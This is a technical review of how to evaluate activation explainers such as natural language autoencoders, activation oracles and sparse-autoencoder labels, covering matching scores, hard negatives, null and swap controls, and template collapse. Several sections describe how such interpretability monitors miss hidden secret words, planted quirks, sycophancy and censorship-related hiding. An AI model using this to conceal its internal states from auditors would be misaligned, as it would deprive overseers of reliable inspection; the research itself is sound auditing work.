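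An NLA's reconstructor is much cheaper, because it only has to read each explanation once. You turn each explanation into an estimated activation and check which real activation is closest. The raw similarity can mislead, since activations from one layer often point in broadly similar directions. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, corrects for this by measuring the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations, and using it as a floor:

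corrected score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

For example, if matched pairs have a similarity of 0.9 and mismatched pairs 0.6, the corrected score is 0.75. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84, which is well above chance. But this average doesn't show whether the right activation scores higher than the closest wrong one, so it's worth calculating retrieval accuracy too.

The reconstructor was trained together with the verbalizer, so it may be able to use wording that would be uninformative to any other reader. Dingeto checked for this on synthetic data by substituting a reconstructor that had never been trained on the pair's explanations. The corrected score fell by 0.17 to 0.38. True claims still affected the reconstruction about as much as before, which suggests that the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï,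 2026) reports a similar test on two released NLAs, using each one's reconstructor on the other's explanations. Gemma's reconstructor did as well as Qwen's own on Qwen's explanations, but on Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor did better in some tests.

Denamganaï also proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean. For example, a verbalizer could always write "nurse" for "surgeon" and "surgeon" for "nurse", and a reconstructor could swap them back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but a human reader would misread both words every time. The verbalizer's own likelihoods would not reveal the problem either, because the swapped text depends on the activation just as much as the original did.

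One scorer is an independent reader, either a person or a language model, who reads an explanation and picks the right match from several candidates. A reader can't make sense of raw activations, so the candidates have to be source texts or short descriptions of them. Of the three scorers, this is the closest to what an auditor does, but the result also depends on how good the reader is. Using more than one scorer helps to locate a problem. If the explainer's likelihoods identify the activation but a reader can't, the explanation probably contains information in a form that people can't use. If both fail, collapse is more likely.

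Even a perfect match doesn't make an explanation true, for the reason that Šekrst and Geld give.

### Why random negatives make the test too easy

The wrong options in a matching test are its negatives. If you choose them at random from a varied collection of text, almost any hint about the topic is enough to find the right answer. Suppose an explainer names the topic of each text correctly and reveals nothing else, and you test it on three constructed batches of 64 activations:

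| Batch | Retrieval accuracy | Information, out of 4.16 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 64 topics, one activation each | 100% | 4.16 |
| 8 topics, eight activations each | 12.5% | 2.08 |
| One topic | 1.56% | 0 |

The explainer is the same in all three rows. In the first it looks perfect, and in the last it looks completely collapsed.

A test with few options can be too easy. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model an NLA explanation and asked it to pick the true continuation of the source text from ten candidates. The judge chose correctly 96.6% to 99.0% of the time with explanations from four released NLAs. That rules out complete collapse, but leaves almost no room to measure improvement or detect a moderate loss of detail.

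Researchers who label the features of sparse autoencoders face the same problem. A label such as "words about hospitals" passes if a judge can use it to predict which texts activate the feature. In the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025), the judge sees four texts chosen for their activation and ten chosen at random. This broad label can score well even if the feature responds only to surgery, because few random texts mention hospitals. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 harder negatives per feature, which are texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being labeled.

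Denamganaï's main experiment compares easy and hard negatives for explainers, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B with about 95 chatbot conversations for each. A language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of each conversation, and the scorer had to find it among nine accounts. In the easy version, the eight wrong accounts described other conversations. In the hard version, they were copies of the true account with one or two claims changed, for example from trademark law to copyright law.

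The score is the fraction of wrong accounts that rank below the true one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5 for any number of options. Denamganaï also measures each scorer's performance with evidence from an unrelated conversation and uses this as a floor. The reported gain is the real evidence's improvement over the floor, as a percentage of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. If the floor is 0.60 and the score is 0.70, the gain is 25%.

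With the easy negatives, scorers that used Qwen's explanations or activations gained 58% to 74%. With the hard ones, a language model reading the explanations gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The same model gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself, so the questions were answerable. Answers from an activation oracle gained 19%, little better than NLA explanations, although the oracle received only one generic question. The explanations clearly varied with the conversation, but these results show that they were insensitive to detail. Calling this partial template collapse would be an inference.

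### Building hard negatives

A useful hard negative has the same topic, format and nearby words as the right answer but differs in something the explanation should mention. You can find such pairs by searching a large collection for the texts or activations most similar to each other, or make them by changing one fact in a text and running the target model again. Two documents that end with the same sentence but differ earlier can test whether an explainer only recovers nearby words.

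The most relevant pairs for an auditor may be ones where the texts look alike but the model reached its answer in different ways. Bazzani and Mossing built such a test by showing 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, with a black square beside one option in each. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong answer in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and checked whether its answer changed. A judge then had to decide from the NLA explanation whether the square had caused the mistake. An explanation that only describes the squares doesn't help the judge, because the squares are present in every case.

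Hard negatives can be too hard, because an explainer can't report a difference that the activation doesn't contain. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that this limits their test, since scores stopped improving after the first 100 training iterations. In a similar test on two other models, Denamganaï found that a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. The explainer was at fault there, because the activation contained the information. For factual details, the activation is more often the limitation. Dingeto's probes on Qwen2.5-7B activations recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy after correcting for chance, compared with about 18% for the general subject. It's therefore worth training a probe on the hard pairs before blaming the explainer, although a failed probe doesn't prove that the information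 is absent.

The way negative examples are built can also give away the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports this problem in tests of sparse-autoencoder labels, where a language model sees short texts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. Across 1,001 stored runs on GPT-2 features, negative examples, whose marked words don't fit the label, had an average of 3.6 marks, while positive examples had 1.9. A rule that counted the marks and ignored the label was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over positive and negative examples, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. The rule relied on knowing how many marks the negative examples had, but a version without that knowledge still reached about 90%. Chen didn't find that the flaw had changed which features ranked highest, so it mainly affects how much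 an absolute score means.

Edited accounts can also contain clues to which account is true. In Denamganaï's hard lineups, the language model scored about 0.60 with evidence from an unrelated conversation, but it should have scored 0.50 if the options contained no such clues. The true account may have read more naturally, or shared the most wording with the others. Rewording the true account makes shared wording a less useful clue. When Denamganaï did this, the scorers based on reconstructors no longer showed a significant gain, although a language model reading the explanations still did.

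Chen recommends two controls that also apply to explainers. One is to report how well the best simple rule does without the explanation. The other is to repeat the test with shuffled explanations, which should lower the score to that rule's level or below. On texts that Chen built without the usual clues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it was given the real explanation and at 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one.

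### Hard-negative separation during NLA training

Lek and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether NLA training makes explanations more or less specific. They took texts from 12 classification datasets, paired each with one that used similar words, and wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. Their example is "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", with the question "Who lent the book?" A judge model reads one explanation, without the source text, and assigns a probability to each answer. They define the hard-negative separation as

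separation = log( p(y | z_matched) / p(y | z_hard) )

Here y is the right answer for the first text, z_matched is the explanation of that text, and z_hard is the explanation of its near neighbour. An explanation that mentions only that a book was lent scores zero, because it supports both answers equally. If the judge gives "Alice" a probability of 90% after reading the matched explanation and 10% after reading the other, the separation is log 9, or about 2.2 nats.

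They retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B with the standard reconstruction reward, and tested them on 658 pairs. After the warm start, the separation was about 0.6 to 1.1 nats, depending on the model. It rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within the first few hundred updates and then levelled off. Flow-NLA, their variant with a different reward, did about as well or slightly worse.

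Most of the increase came from the mismatch penalty, which measures how far the wrong explanation pushes the judge away from the right answer. The penalty grew from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86 nats, while the benefit of the matched explanation over no explanation grew only from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49. This difference is better explained by how the two quantities are calculated than by the explanations mostly becoming more misleading. The judge starts at 50%, so a matched explanation can add at most log 2 = 0.69 nats, while the penalty has no upper limit. Each text is also the hard negative for its partner, so an explanation that strongly favours the wrong answer for its partner strongly favours the right answer for its own text. Over both texts in a pair, the separation is the average log-odds that the judge gives to the right answer. Those odds rose from 1.8:1–3:1 after the warm start to 3.3:1–11:1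 later.

This is good evidence against a general collapse under reconstruction training. If the explanations had been drifting towards stock phrases that fit any text, the separation would have fallen towards zero. Bazzani and Mossing's results also support this conclusion. They trained 12 NLAs on a different model, using four recipes with three random seeds each, and average scores improved on all their evaluations in the first 100 iterations. After that the results diverged. Explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and less useful for dating a passage from an old book, even as reconstruction kept improving. An NLA can therefore become less informative about some subjects without collapsing overall.

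Lek and colleagues' result is an average, so explanations could still collapse at particular kinds of token. They took each activation from the last token of an ordinary text, so the test provides little evidence about punctuation in the middle of a document, or about hidden goals and suspicions. It also doesn't cover activation oracles. The explanations became more specific but not more accurate, since unsupported claims increased over the same period.

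Different negatives probably explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and Denamganaï's finding that NLA explanations are poor at separating true accounts from edited ones. Two real texts with similar wording tend to differ in several ways, and a judge can use any difference that is relevant to the question. An edited account may differ from the true one in a single detail, which the explanation may omit or get wrong. Together, the two studies suggest that NLA explanations convey more than the topic but lose many finer details.

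### Batch size, topic mix and error bars

The size of the batch limits what a matching test can detect. The maximum score is 4.16 nats for a batch of 64 and 6.91 nats for a batch of 1,000. If each explanation fits one in 100 activations, retrieval accuracy with 63 random negatives would be about 74%. If training improved the explanations until each fitted one in 1,000, accuracy would rise to 97%, and further improvement would barely show. A score close to the maximum suggests that you need a larger batch or harder negatives. Scores from batches of different sizes aren't directly comparable, so it's best to use the same batch size, and preferably the same activations, at every checkpoint.

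The mix of topics should also stay the same. With labelled topics, you can split the information into two parts:

I(h;z) = I(topic;z) + I(h;z | topic)

The second term is the information that an explanation provides about its activation once you know the topic. You can estimate it by running the matching test separately within each topic and averaging the results, weighted by how common each topic is. In the batch with eight topics, the constructed explainer that names only the topic gets 2.08 nats for the first term and zero for the second. An explainer that is collapsed among similar activations will have a low second term even if its total is high.

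Activations from the same document tend to succeed or fail together, so error bars need to come from resampling whole documents rather than individual activations. Denamganaï therefore resamples whole conversations. With 96 conversations and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, however many explanations you draw from each. In a retrieval test, resampling can put the same activation among the candidates twice. No explanation can tell the copies apart, so accuracy drops even though the explanations are no worse. Scoring many separate batches and resampling the batches avoids this.

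Resampling the texts doesn't show how much the result would change if you trained the explainer again. Bazzani and Mossing trained each version of their NLA with three random seeds and plotted each seed's results alongside intervals from resampling the test items. In one evaluation, which tested whether explanations reveal that the model had made something up, results varied so much between seeds that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use it to compare versions.

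## Checking that the explanation depends on the activation

A matching test shows whether explanations identify their activations, but not how the explainer produced those explanations. The question put to an oracle may reveal the answer. An explainer may recover the words near the activation and describe those, or fill in an answer from its own knowledge. The explanation can then fit the activation perfectly but reveal nothing about the target model that you couldn't have learned without the explainer.

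An NLA avoids the first problem because its prompt is always the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore put more weight on what an NLA volunteers than on what an oracle says when prompted. If you ask an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question itself suggests a plausible answer. The other two problems affect both kinds of explainer. Four controls help to find the source of an answer:

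| Control | What you do | Good result | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null activation | Remove the activation, or replace it with a mean or random vector | Accuracy falls to that of a default guess | The question or the explainer's own knowledge is enough |
| Swap | Keep the question but use another case's activation | The answer changes to suit the other case | The explainer gives stock answers, or the question determines the answer |
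| Same tokens | Use activations from identical words that follow different earlier text | The answer reflects the earlier text | The explainer relies on the words themselves, or the activations don't contain the difference |
| Text only | Give a language model the text and no activation | The explainer is right where the reader is wrong | The explainer may be accurate, but only about things the text already reveals |

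### Removing or replacing the activation

The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues add a rescaled activation to the vector at a placeholder token, so you can remove the activation by skipping this addition. Adding a vector of zeros instead won't work, because the formula divides by the activation's length. A random vector is rescaled to the same length as a real activation would be, so it tests whether the oracle's answer depends on the vector's direction or only on something having been added.

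The mean activation is often a more useful replacement. It keeps what all activations at that layer have in common and removes whatever is particular to one of them. If you average only over activations on the same topic, you can measure how much the explainer gets from the original activation beyond its topic. Explainers don't normally train on any of these replacements, so a strange answer means little, but a good answer must have come from somewhere other than the original activation.

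Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda got that result when they used an oracle to test whether Qwen3, a Chinese model, was hiding information about the persecution of Falun Gong, the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square, and the detention of Uyghurs. The oracle always distinguished these topics from banal ones, but on the first two it sometimes revealed more with no activation than with one. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has the same knowledge, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened the censorship. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation as text also did about as well as the oracle, and sometimes better. The oracle's answers may well have been true, but they weren't evidence about what the target was representing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends a no-activation test as a standard check.

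A null-activation test can miss a subtler version of the problem, in which the explainer reads a name from the activation and supplies the rest itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this by fine-tuning a target Llama model on biographies of invented people. They then questioned an explainer trained on LatentQA data but not on the biographies. When the biographies followed the stereotypes associated with each name, the explainer gave the right country 72% of the time. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts between people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the explainer's answers matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up facts, accuracy was zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts.

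They also ran the reverse experiment, training the explainer on the made-up facts but not training the target on them. The explainer's answers matched the made-up facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these matches were probably due to chance. But an explainer that reported only what the target had learned would have had none of these facts to report.

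Other explainers can score above zero. The oracle that Karvonen and colleagues tested sometimes gave a secret word that the target had learned only in fine-tuning. The best test facts are therefore ones that the target has learned and the explainer hasn't, because a correct answer then probably came from the activation.

### Swapping activations under a fixed question

Suppose you replace the activation from the first section's invented surgeon text with one from the overdue-rent text. If you ask an oracle "What is the surgeon about to pick up?", it may still answer "a scalpel", because the question mentions a surgeon. A neutral question, such as "What comes next?", avoids this hint. You can then score each answer against both texts. Answers that fit the text the new activation came from depend on the activation, while answers that fit neither text are probably stock answers.

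*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a clear pass for a different kind of reader. DeepSeek V3 worked on a problem while processing meaningless filler tokens, and a judge model tried to identify what it was computing, using a list of 50 tokens decoded from its activations. The judge's first guess was right 74.6% of the time. When the judge received the list from another example instead, its first guess matched the original answer only 0.6% of the time.

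In the arithmetic test by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, the oracle kept predicting "10" and "12" for every problem, whether it received activations from the whole prompt or only from the formatting tokens just before the answer. Swapping the activations between problems would have changed its predictions very little, which would count as a failure. This is close to template collapse on one type of question, though calling it that is an inference.

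Identical answers don't prove that the activation has no effect. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen-based oracles often answer "No" to yes/no questions regardless of the case. On a test for sycophancy, where the target changes its answer to please the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. They then compared the scores the oracle gave "Yes" and "No". The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is again 0.5. The oracle's AUC was 0.83, so its probabilities contained information about sycophancy that its answers didn't reveal.

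Bauer and colleagues attribute the poor sycophancy results of Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda largely to this default "No". That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier study also measured AUC and got only 0.60 when the oracle received the model's full response. But that AUC came from just ten sycophantic responses and ten others, so its standard error is about 0.13. The two studies also used different tasks, so they don't settle how well oracles detect sycophancy.

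You can also prevent the question from influencing the reading by asking it later. Zhao and colleagues train one model to turn the activation into text without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, you can check whether the text lacked the information or the second model missed it. As a simple check for collapse, they also count identical outputs for different inputs, and find them in at most 0.4% of cases. This check wouldn't catch stock claims in varied wording. The first model also learns to reconstruct the source text, so the method is text inversion by design.

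### Identical tokens and text inversion

Oracles are trained heavily on text inversion, with about 600,000 examples in which the task is to predict nearby words. Suppose a model has been working on modular arithmetic and then writes "Wait". If the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may have detected the uncertainty, or it may have recovered the phrase "modular arithmetic" and guessed that the model was unsure.

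Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda designed a test in which recovering the nearby words wouldn't help. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version missing essential information. In one pair, the first prompt gave the length and width of a swimming pool and the second gave only its floor area. They ran the target on both versions and collected 54 neutral phrases that appeared in both sets of responses, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received only the activations from these phrases and had to judge whether the problem lacked information.

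The oracle gave the same judgement for the complete and incomplete versions of a problem in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems. Since only one judgement differed, the rate for the incomplete problems must have been between 57% and 61%, so the oracle's warnings did not help distinguish incomplete problems from complete ones.

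The judgements may also have matched for two other reasons. The oracle may have assigned a slightly higher probability to "missing" for the incomplete problems, but not enough to change its final judgement. Or the phrases' activations may not have encoded that information was missing, particularly if the model hadn't detected the gap. A probe could help check this, as with hard negatives.

The researchers also edited the target's reasoning so that it backtracked for a different reason, without changing the probed text. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. The original reasoning used an algebraic identity, and the edited version checked the last digit. The probed text was ". Wait," both times, and the oracle's answer correctly changed to mention digits. But "units digit" had appeared immediately before the probed text. Across 15 edited examples, every correct change restated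 a keyword that appeared immediately before the probed text.

So the oracle does use the activation, but the activation contains information about earlier words as well as the current one. A same-token test rules out an answer based only on the probed words, but not one based on earlier text that the explainer has recovered from the activation. To rule out both, a test has to keep the whole text the same while changing the model's state.

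*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* provides such a test. It uses three versions of each base model, each concealing a different word (moon, ship or snow). At positions where all the text was identical and contained none of these words, the NLA explanations named the version's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the text was the same. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, because all three versions shared the same verbalizer, without further training.

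This is strong evidence that NLA explanations can depend on more than the text, at least for a single word that fine-tuning has made prominent, but it doesn't show that they can describe a chain of reasoning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a slightly more complex case by combining the activations of three words to represent the missing fourth word of an analogy. The explanations could just name a word associated with one of the three, so the researchers checked what the third word's activation evoked by itself. Their controls indicate that the fourth word came from the combined vector.

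AObench, a benchmark for oracles by Bauer and colleagues, includes a same-token test suited to routine use. The test gives an oracle activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully. Bauer and colleagues' improved training substantially raised the score.

### Comparing the explainer with a reader of the text

If the text alone is enough to answer a question, a correct answer from the explainer is little evidence about the target's internal state. Li and colleagues found this problem in a set of questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate explainers, such as which currency a country uses. An explainer trained on LatentQA data and given Llama's activations was right 64% of the time, as was an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. With Ministral, another open model, the text-only copy did better, at 68% compared with 61%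 for the explainer.

They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction, which also averaged 64%. The matching scores show that the explainer could get its results by inverting text, though they don't prove that it does. The evaluations that Fraser-Taliante and colleagues use to track NLA training have the same limitation. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably score high on all of them, so the scores are useful for comparing NLAs but can't show that an NLA reveals more than the text.

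The amount of text you give the reader determines what the comparison can show. In a set of 181 backtracking cases, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda gave a language model only the words at the probed position, and it never identified the reason for backtracking. When they added the user's prompt, it was right in 51 cases. The oracle did better than the language model did with either input, but across roughly 2,300 cases, only about 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. About 5% remained after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, and only those would help an auditor who already has the transcript.

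Using more activations can change the result. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues' original oracle did worse with only the last activation than a text reader did with the full context. The oracle matched the text reader with about 20 activations and did better with 50.

However, an ordinary language model may be too weak a baseline, because it hasn't been trained on this kind of question as the oracle has. It would be fairer to compare the oracle with a second model trained on the same questions and answers, but given the text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the text model performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't consider the run strong evidence. Even if the result held up and the oracle were no better for monitoring, it could still show that a particular activation contains the information, which a text model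 can't do.

Steering can test whether the explainer detects something that isn't yet visible in the text. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda added a "pirate" vector to the target's activations at different strengths. At a strength of 0.15, the output was almost the same as without steering, and a language model reading it noticed no change, but the oracle detected the shift. This is one of the oracle's best results, although it comes from a single concept, and personas of this kind are common in its training data.

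The other positive results are weaker evidence of deeper reading. The oracle picked the right reason for backtracking from four options 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the probed words. There were just 15 questions, so the oracle's lead is about three answers. It also beat a text reader at predicting the previous token (45% against 19.5%, on a score that combines precision and recall) and the next one (38% against 29.8%). This shows the oracle gets real information from activations, but token prediction is the task that makes up most of its training.

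### Concepts that an oracle learns not to report

An explainer can pass all these controls on average and still fail to report one concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. The oracle for the "leaf" model was especially bad at finding "leaf".

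The effect was clearest for models that gave hints about their secret word and were trained only on secret-word data. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word only 35%. For models that refused to discuss the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

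The information was still reaching the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's late-layer activations identified the hidden word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word recovered, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the oracle turned the information into an answer. The oracle was often confident in the wrong word, so an auditor couldn't have relied on low confidence to catch the errors.

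Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same pattern with broader behaviours in small OLMo models that had either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. An oracle trained on an Italian-food model detected that preference poorly, even in models that had acquired it through other training methods. But it detected the submarine fixation about as well as an oracle trained on a model with neither quirk.

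They suggest that the oracle learns to ignore anything that is always present. Its training answers concern what differs between prompts. If every activation carries a trace of Italian food, no correct answer mentions it, so training favours oracles that leave it out. This explanation is speculative, but it fits both studies. If it is right, a swap test on ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the oracle can still distinguish the prompts.

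Both studies planted artificial quirks, so the effect may be weaker for behaviour that develops gradually. It still matters for audits, because an auditor may only have access to a model that already has the hidden behaviour. Training an oracle on an earlier checkpoint could help if the behaviour appeared after that point, but if the behaviour arose in pretraining, there may be no checkpoint without it.

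### The randomised-label gap

The controls so far require a finished explainer. An appendix to the NLA paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes a check that you can run during the warm start, when the verbalizer learns from teacher-written descriptions. They train it once with the correct descriptions and once with randomised ones, which no longer match the activations, and compare the final losses:

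gap = L(randomised) − L(correct)

The formula in the appendix has the subtraction reversed, but the accompanying text makes clear that a larger advantage for the correct descriptions is better.

With randomised descriptions, the verbalizer can still learn the format, the stock phrases and how often each topic comes up, but not which description belongs to which activation. If it learns everything available in each run, the loss approaches H(z) with randomised descriptions and H(z|h) with correctly matched ones, so the gap approaches the mutual information, I(h;z). In practice neither run is perfect, so the gap is only a rough estimate.

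Suppose the losses are 2.0 and 1.8 nats per token and the descriptions average 150 tokens. The gap is 0.2 × 150 = 30 nats per description. If both losses were 2.0, the verbalizer would have learned to write like the teacher without learning to use the activation, which is how template collapse would look at this stage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the gap to choose how much to scale the activation before inserting it into the verbalizer's prompt. Across several open models, a good setting was roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. They caution that a large scale can shift the loss before any training, which makes scales harder to compare. The losses should come from examples the verbalizer hasn't trained on, because a model that sees the same random pairs repeatedly can memorize them and make the gap look too small.

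A large gap may come mostly from topic. You could check this by shuffling the descriptions only within each topic, so that a medical activation gets the description of another medical text. The remaining gap would estimate how much the verbalizer has learned about differences between activations on the same topic. Either shuffle measures only how well the verbalizer uses activations to predict the teacher's descriptions. Reinforcement learning changes what the verbalizer writes, so the swap and same-token tests are still necessary after that training.

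## Why generic explanations still get acceptable scores

Most published scores for explainers measure things like whether the claims are true or whether a second model can rebuild the activation. They don't test whether an explanation depends on its activation, so an explainer can score well by reusing a few general sentences.

Suppose there are 1,000 activations, 100 from each of ten topics. One explainer can only give ten sentences, such as "This is a medical text", and always picks the one for the right topic. Another writes a separate explanation for each activation and includes every detail the tests cover.

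| Test | Ten stock sentences | Specific explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 100% | 100% |
| Yes/no questions about the topic | 100% | 100% |
| Yes/no questions about details | 50% | 100% |
| Picking the source text over one random text | 95% | 100% |
| Picking the source text over one on the same topic | 50% | 100% |
| Picking the source text out of all 1,000 | 1% | 100% |

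The score is 95% because about one in ten random texts shares the topic, and the judge then has to guess. Someone who ran only the first, second and fourth tests would see almost no difference between the two explainers.

### True claims and topic questions

A judge model usually measures correctness by splitting an explanation into claims and comparing each one with the source text. Bazzani and Mossing, for example, calculate the percentage of claims about the text that are correct, leaving out claims the judge can't check. On this measure, "This is a medical text" scores 100% for any medical text. An explanation that makes ten detailed claims and gets seven right scores 70%, although a reader would probably learn more from it.

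Denamganaï traces the problem to entailment. Anything a true description implies is also true, so every activation has a true description as empty as "the model is processing text". An explainer can therefore pass a test that accepts any true description "by saying nothing". Denamganaï measures a description's informativeness as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations it is true of. With logarithms to base 2, each of the ten stock sentences scores 3.3 bits, "the model is processing text" scores zero, and a description that fits only one of the 1,000 activations scores 10. You could apply this to real explanations by checking each claim against a sample of other source texts as well as its own, and giving less credit to claims that fit many of them.

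Training on correctness can make the problem worse. Bazzani and Mossing got vague explanations when they penalized false claims throughout training. For a source text about a university's Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the baseline NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation", and guessed at a university setting without naming one. This explanation avoids the errors about the university, but it would also fit a Korean event at any other university. It still conveys the topic, so it shows a loss of detail, not complete template collapse.

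Classification questions have a similar weakness when the topic is enough to answer them. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83% on a classification test at the start of reinforcement learning and 86% at the end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the activation may lack the remaining information, that the test may be noisy, or that the information may be hard to put into words. Another possibility is that the topic was enough to answer most of the questions and the warm-started explanations already conveyed it. If the topic were enough to answer 70% of yes/no questions and the judge guessed at random on the rest, ten stock sentences would score 85%. It is unknown whether this happened here, but researchers could check for it in any test of this kind by giving the judge only the name of the topic and measuring how much the full explanation improves the score.

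### Scores for feature labels

The same problem affects labels for sparse autoencoder features, which researchers have been scoring for longer. In detection, the usual test, a judge uses the label to decide which texts activate the feature. The label "words about hospitals" can score well even if the feature responds only to surgery. If 2% of random texts mention hospitals, the judge would accept all the surgery texts and reject 98% of the random ones, for a balanced accuracy of 99%. If the negatives were hospital texts that aren't about surgery, the judge would accept those too, and balanced accuracy would fall to 50%.

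*Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that tests with random negatives give high scores to descriptions that are slightly too broad, while descriptions that are too narrow lose points for missing some of the activating texts. Generation tests tend to do the opposite. In these tests, a model writes new texts from the description, and researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. For a feature that activates on surgery, "words about hospitals" would score badly because many of the new texts wouldn't mention surgery. A similar test might work for explainers. A model would write several texts that fit an explanation, and researchers would run the target model on them and measure how close their activations come to the original.

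A broad label can be accurate for many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed labels that experts had written for 722 features of two small language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". Picking out one feature from 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, and the labels provided 6.65 on average, which leaves about seven candidates. This figure somewhat overstates the practical problem, because the features came from different models and layers, and anyone using a label would normally know which model and layer it applied to. Some features may also respond to the same thing, in which case they should share a label.

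The detection test can't reveal this, because two features with the same label and the same activating texts get the same score. McCann proposes comparing each feature with its closest neighbours. The judge gets one text that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour, and picks the one that fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann hasn't yet tried this with a judge model, so its effect on published scores is unknown.

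In some tests, even a blank explanation would get most of the score. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the text snippets that one public tool stores for its features. Without any explanations, the model scored 83% as high as it did when trained with them.

None of these metrics is enough on its own. *FADE* (2025), which scores feature descriptions on several metrics, includes an example of a description that scores well on two of them but almost zero on purity, which measures whether the feature responds to the described concept and little else. According to the paper, fine-tuning an explainer on one metric alone could produce worse descriptions.

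### How much a fixed set of sentences can reconstruct

Reconstruction is harder to score well on with generic explanations, because a verbalizer that writes the same text every time gets an FVE of zero. But a verbalizer with a small set of stock sentences can do much better, and we can calculate exactly how much.

Suppose the verbalizer has K fixed messages. A share pₖ of activations gets message k, and the mean of those activations is μₖ. The reconstructor sees only the message, so it has to return the same vector for every activation in the group. The vector with the lowest average squared error is the group's mean, μₖ. The total variance of the activations splits into two parts:

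E ‖h − h̄‖² = Σₖ pₖ E[ ‖h − μₖ‖² | k ] + Σₖ pₖ ‖μₖ − h̄‖²

The first part is the variance within groups, which is the error that remains when the reconstructor returns the group means. The second is the variance between groups. Since FVE is 1 minus the remaining error divided by the total variance,

best FVE = Σₖ pₖ ‖μₖ − h̄‖² / E ‖h − h̄‖²

The best possible FVE is the between-group share of the variance. This assumes a reconstructor that can return any vector for any message, so a real one will do at most this well. If the verbalizer picks its messages at random, every group has the same mean and the best FVE is zero.

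Suppose that differences between the ten topics in the constructed example account for 40% of the variance. The ten stock sentences would reach an FVE of 0.40. Each sentence carries log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits about the activation, but picking out one of 1,000 activations takes 10 bits, so the sentence identifies the right one only one time in 100. If each topic had ten subtopics, and the 100 subtopics together accounted for 70% of the variance, 100 stock sentences would reach 0.70 but still identify the right activation only one time in ten.

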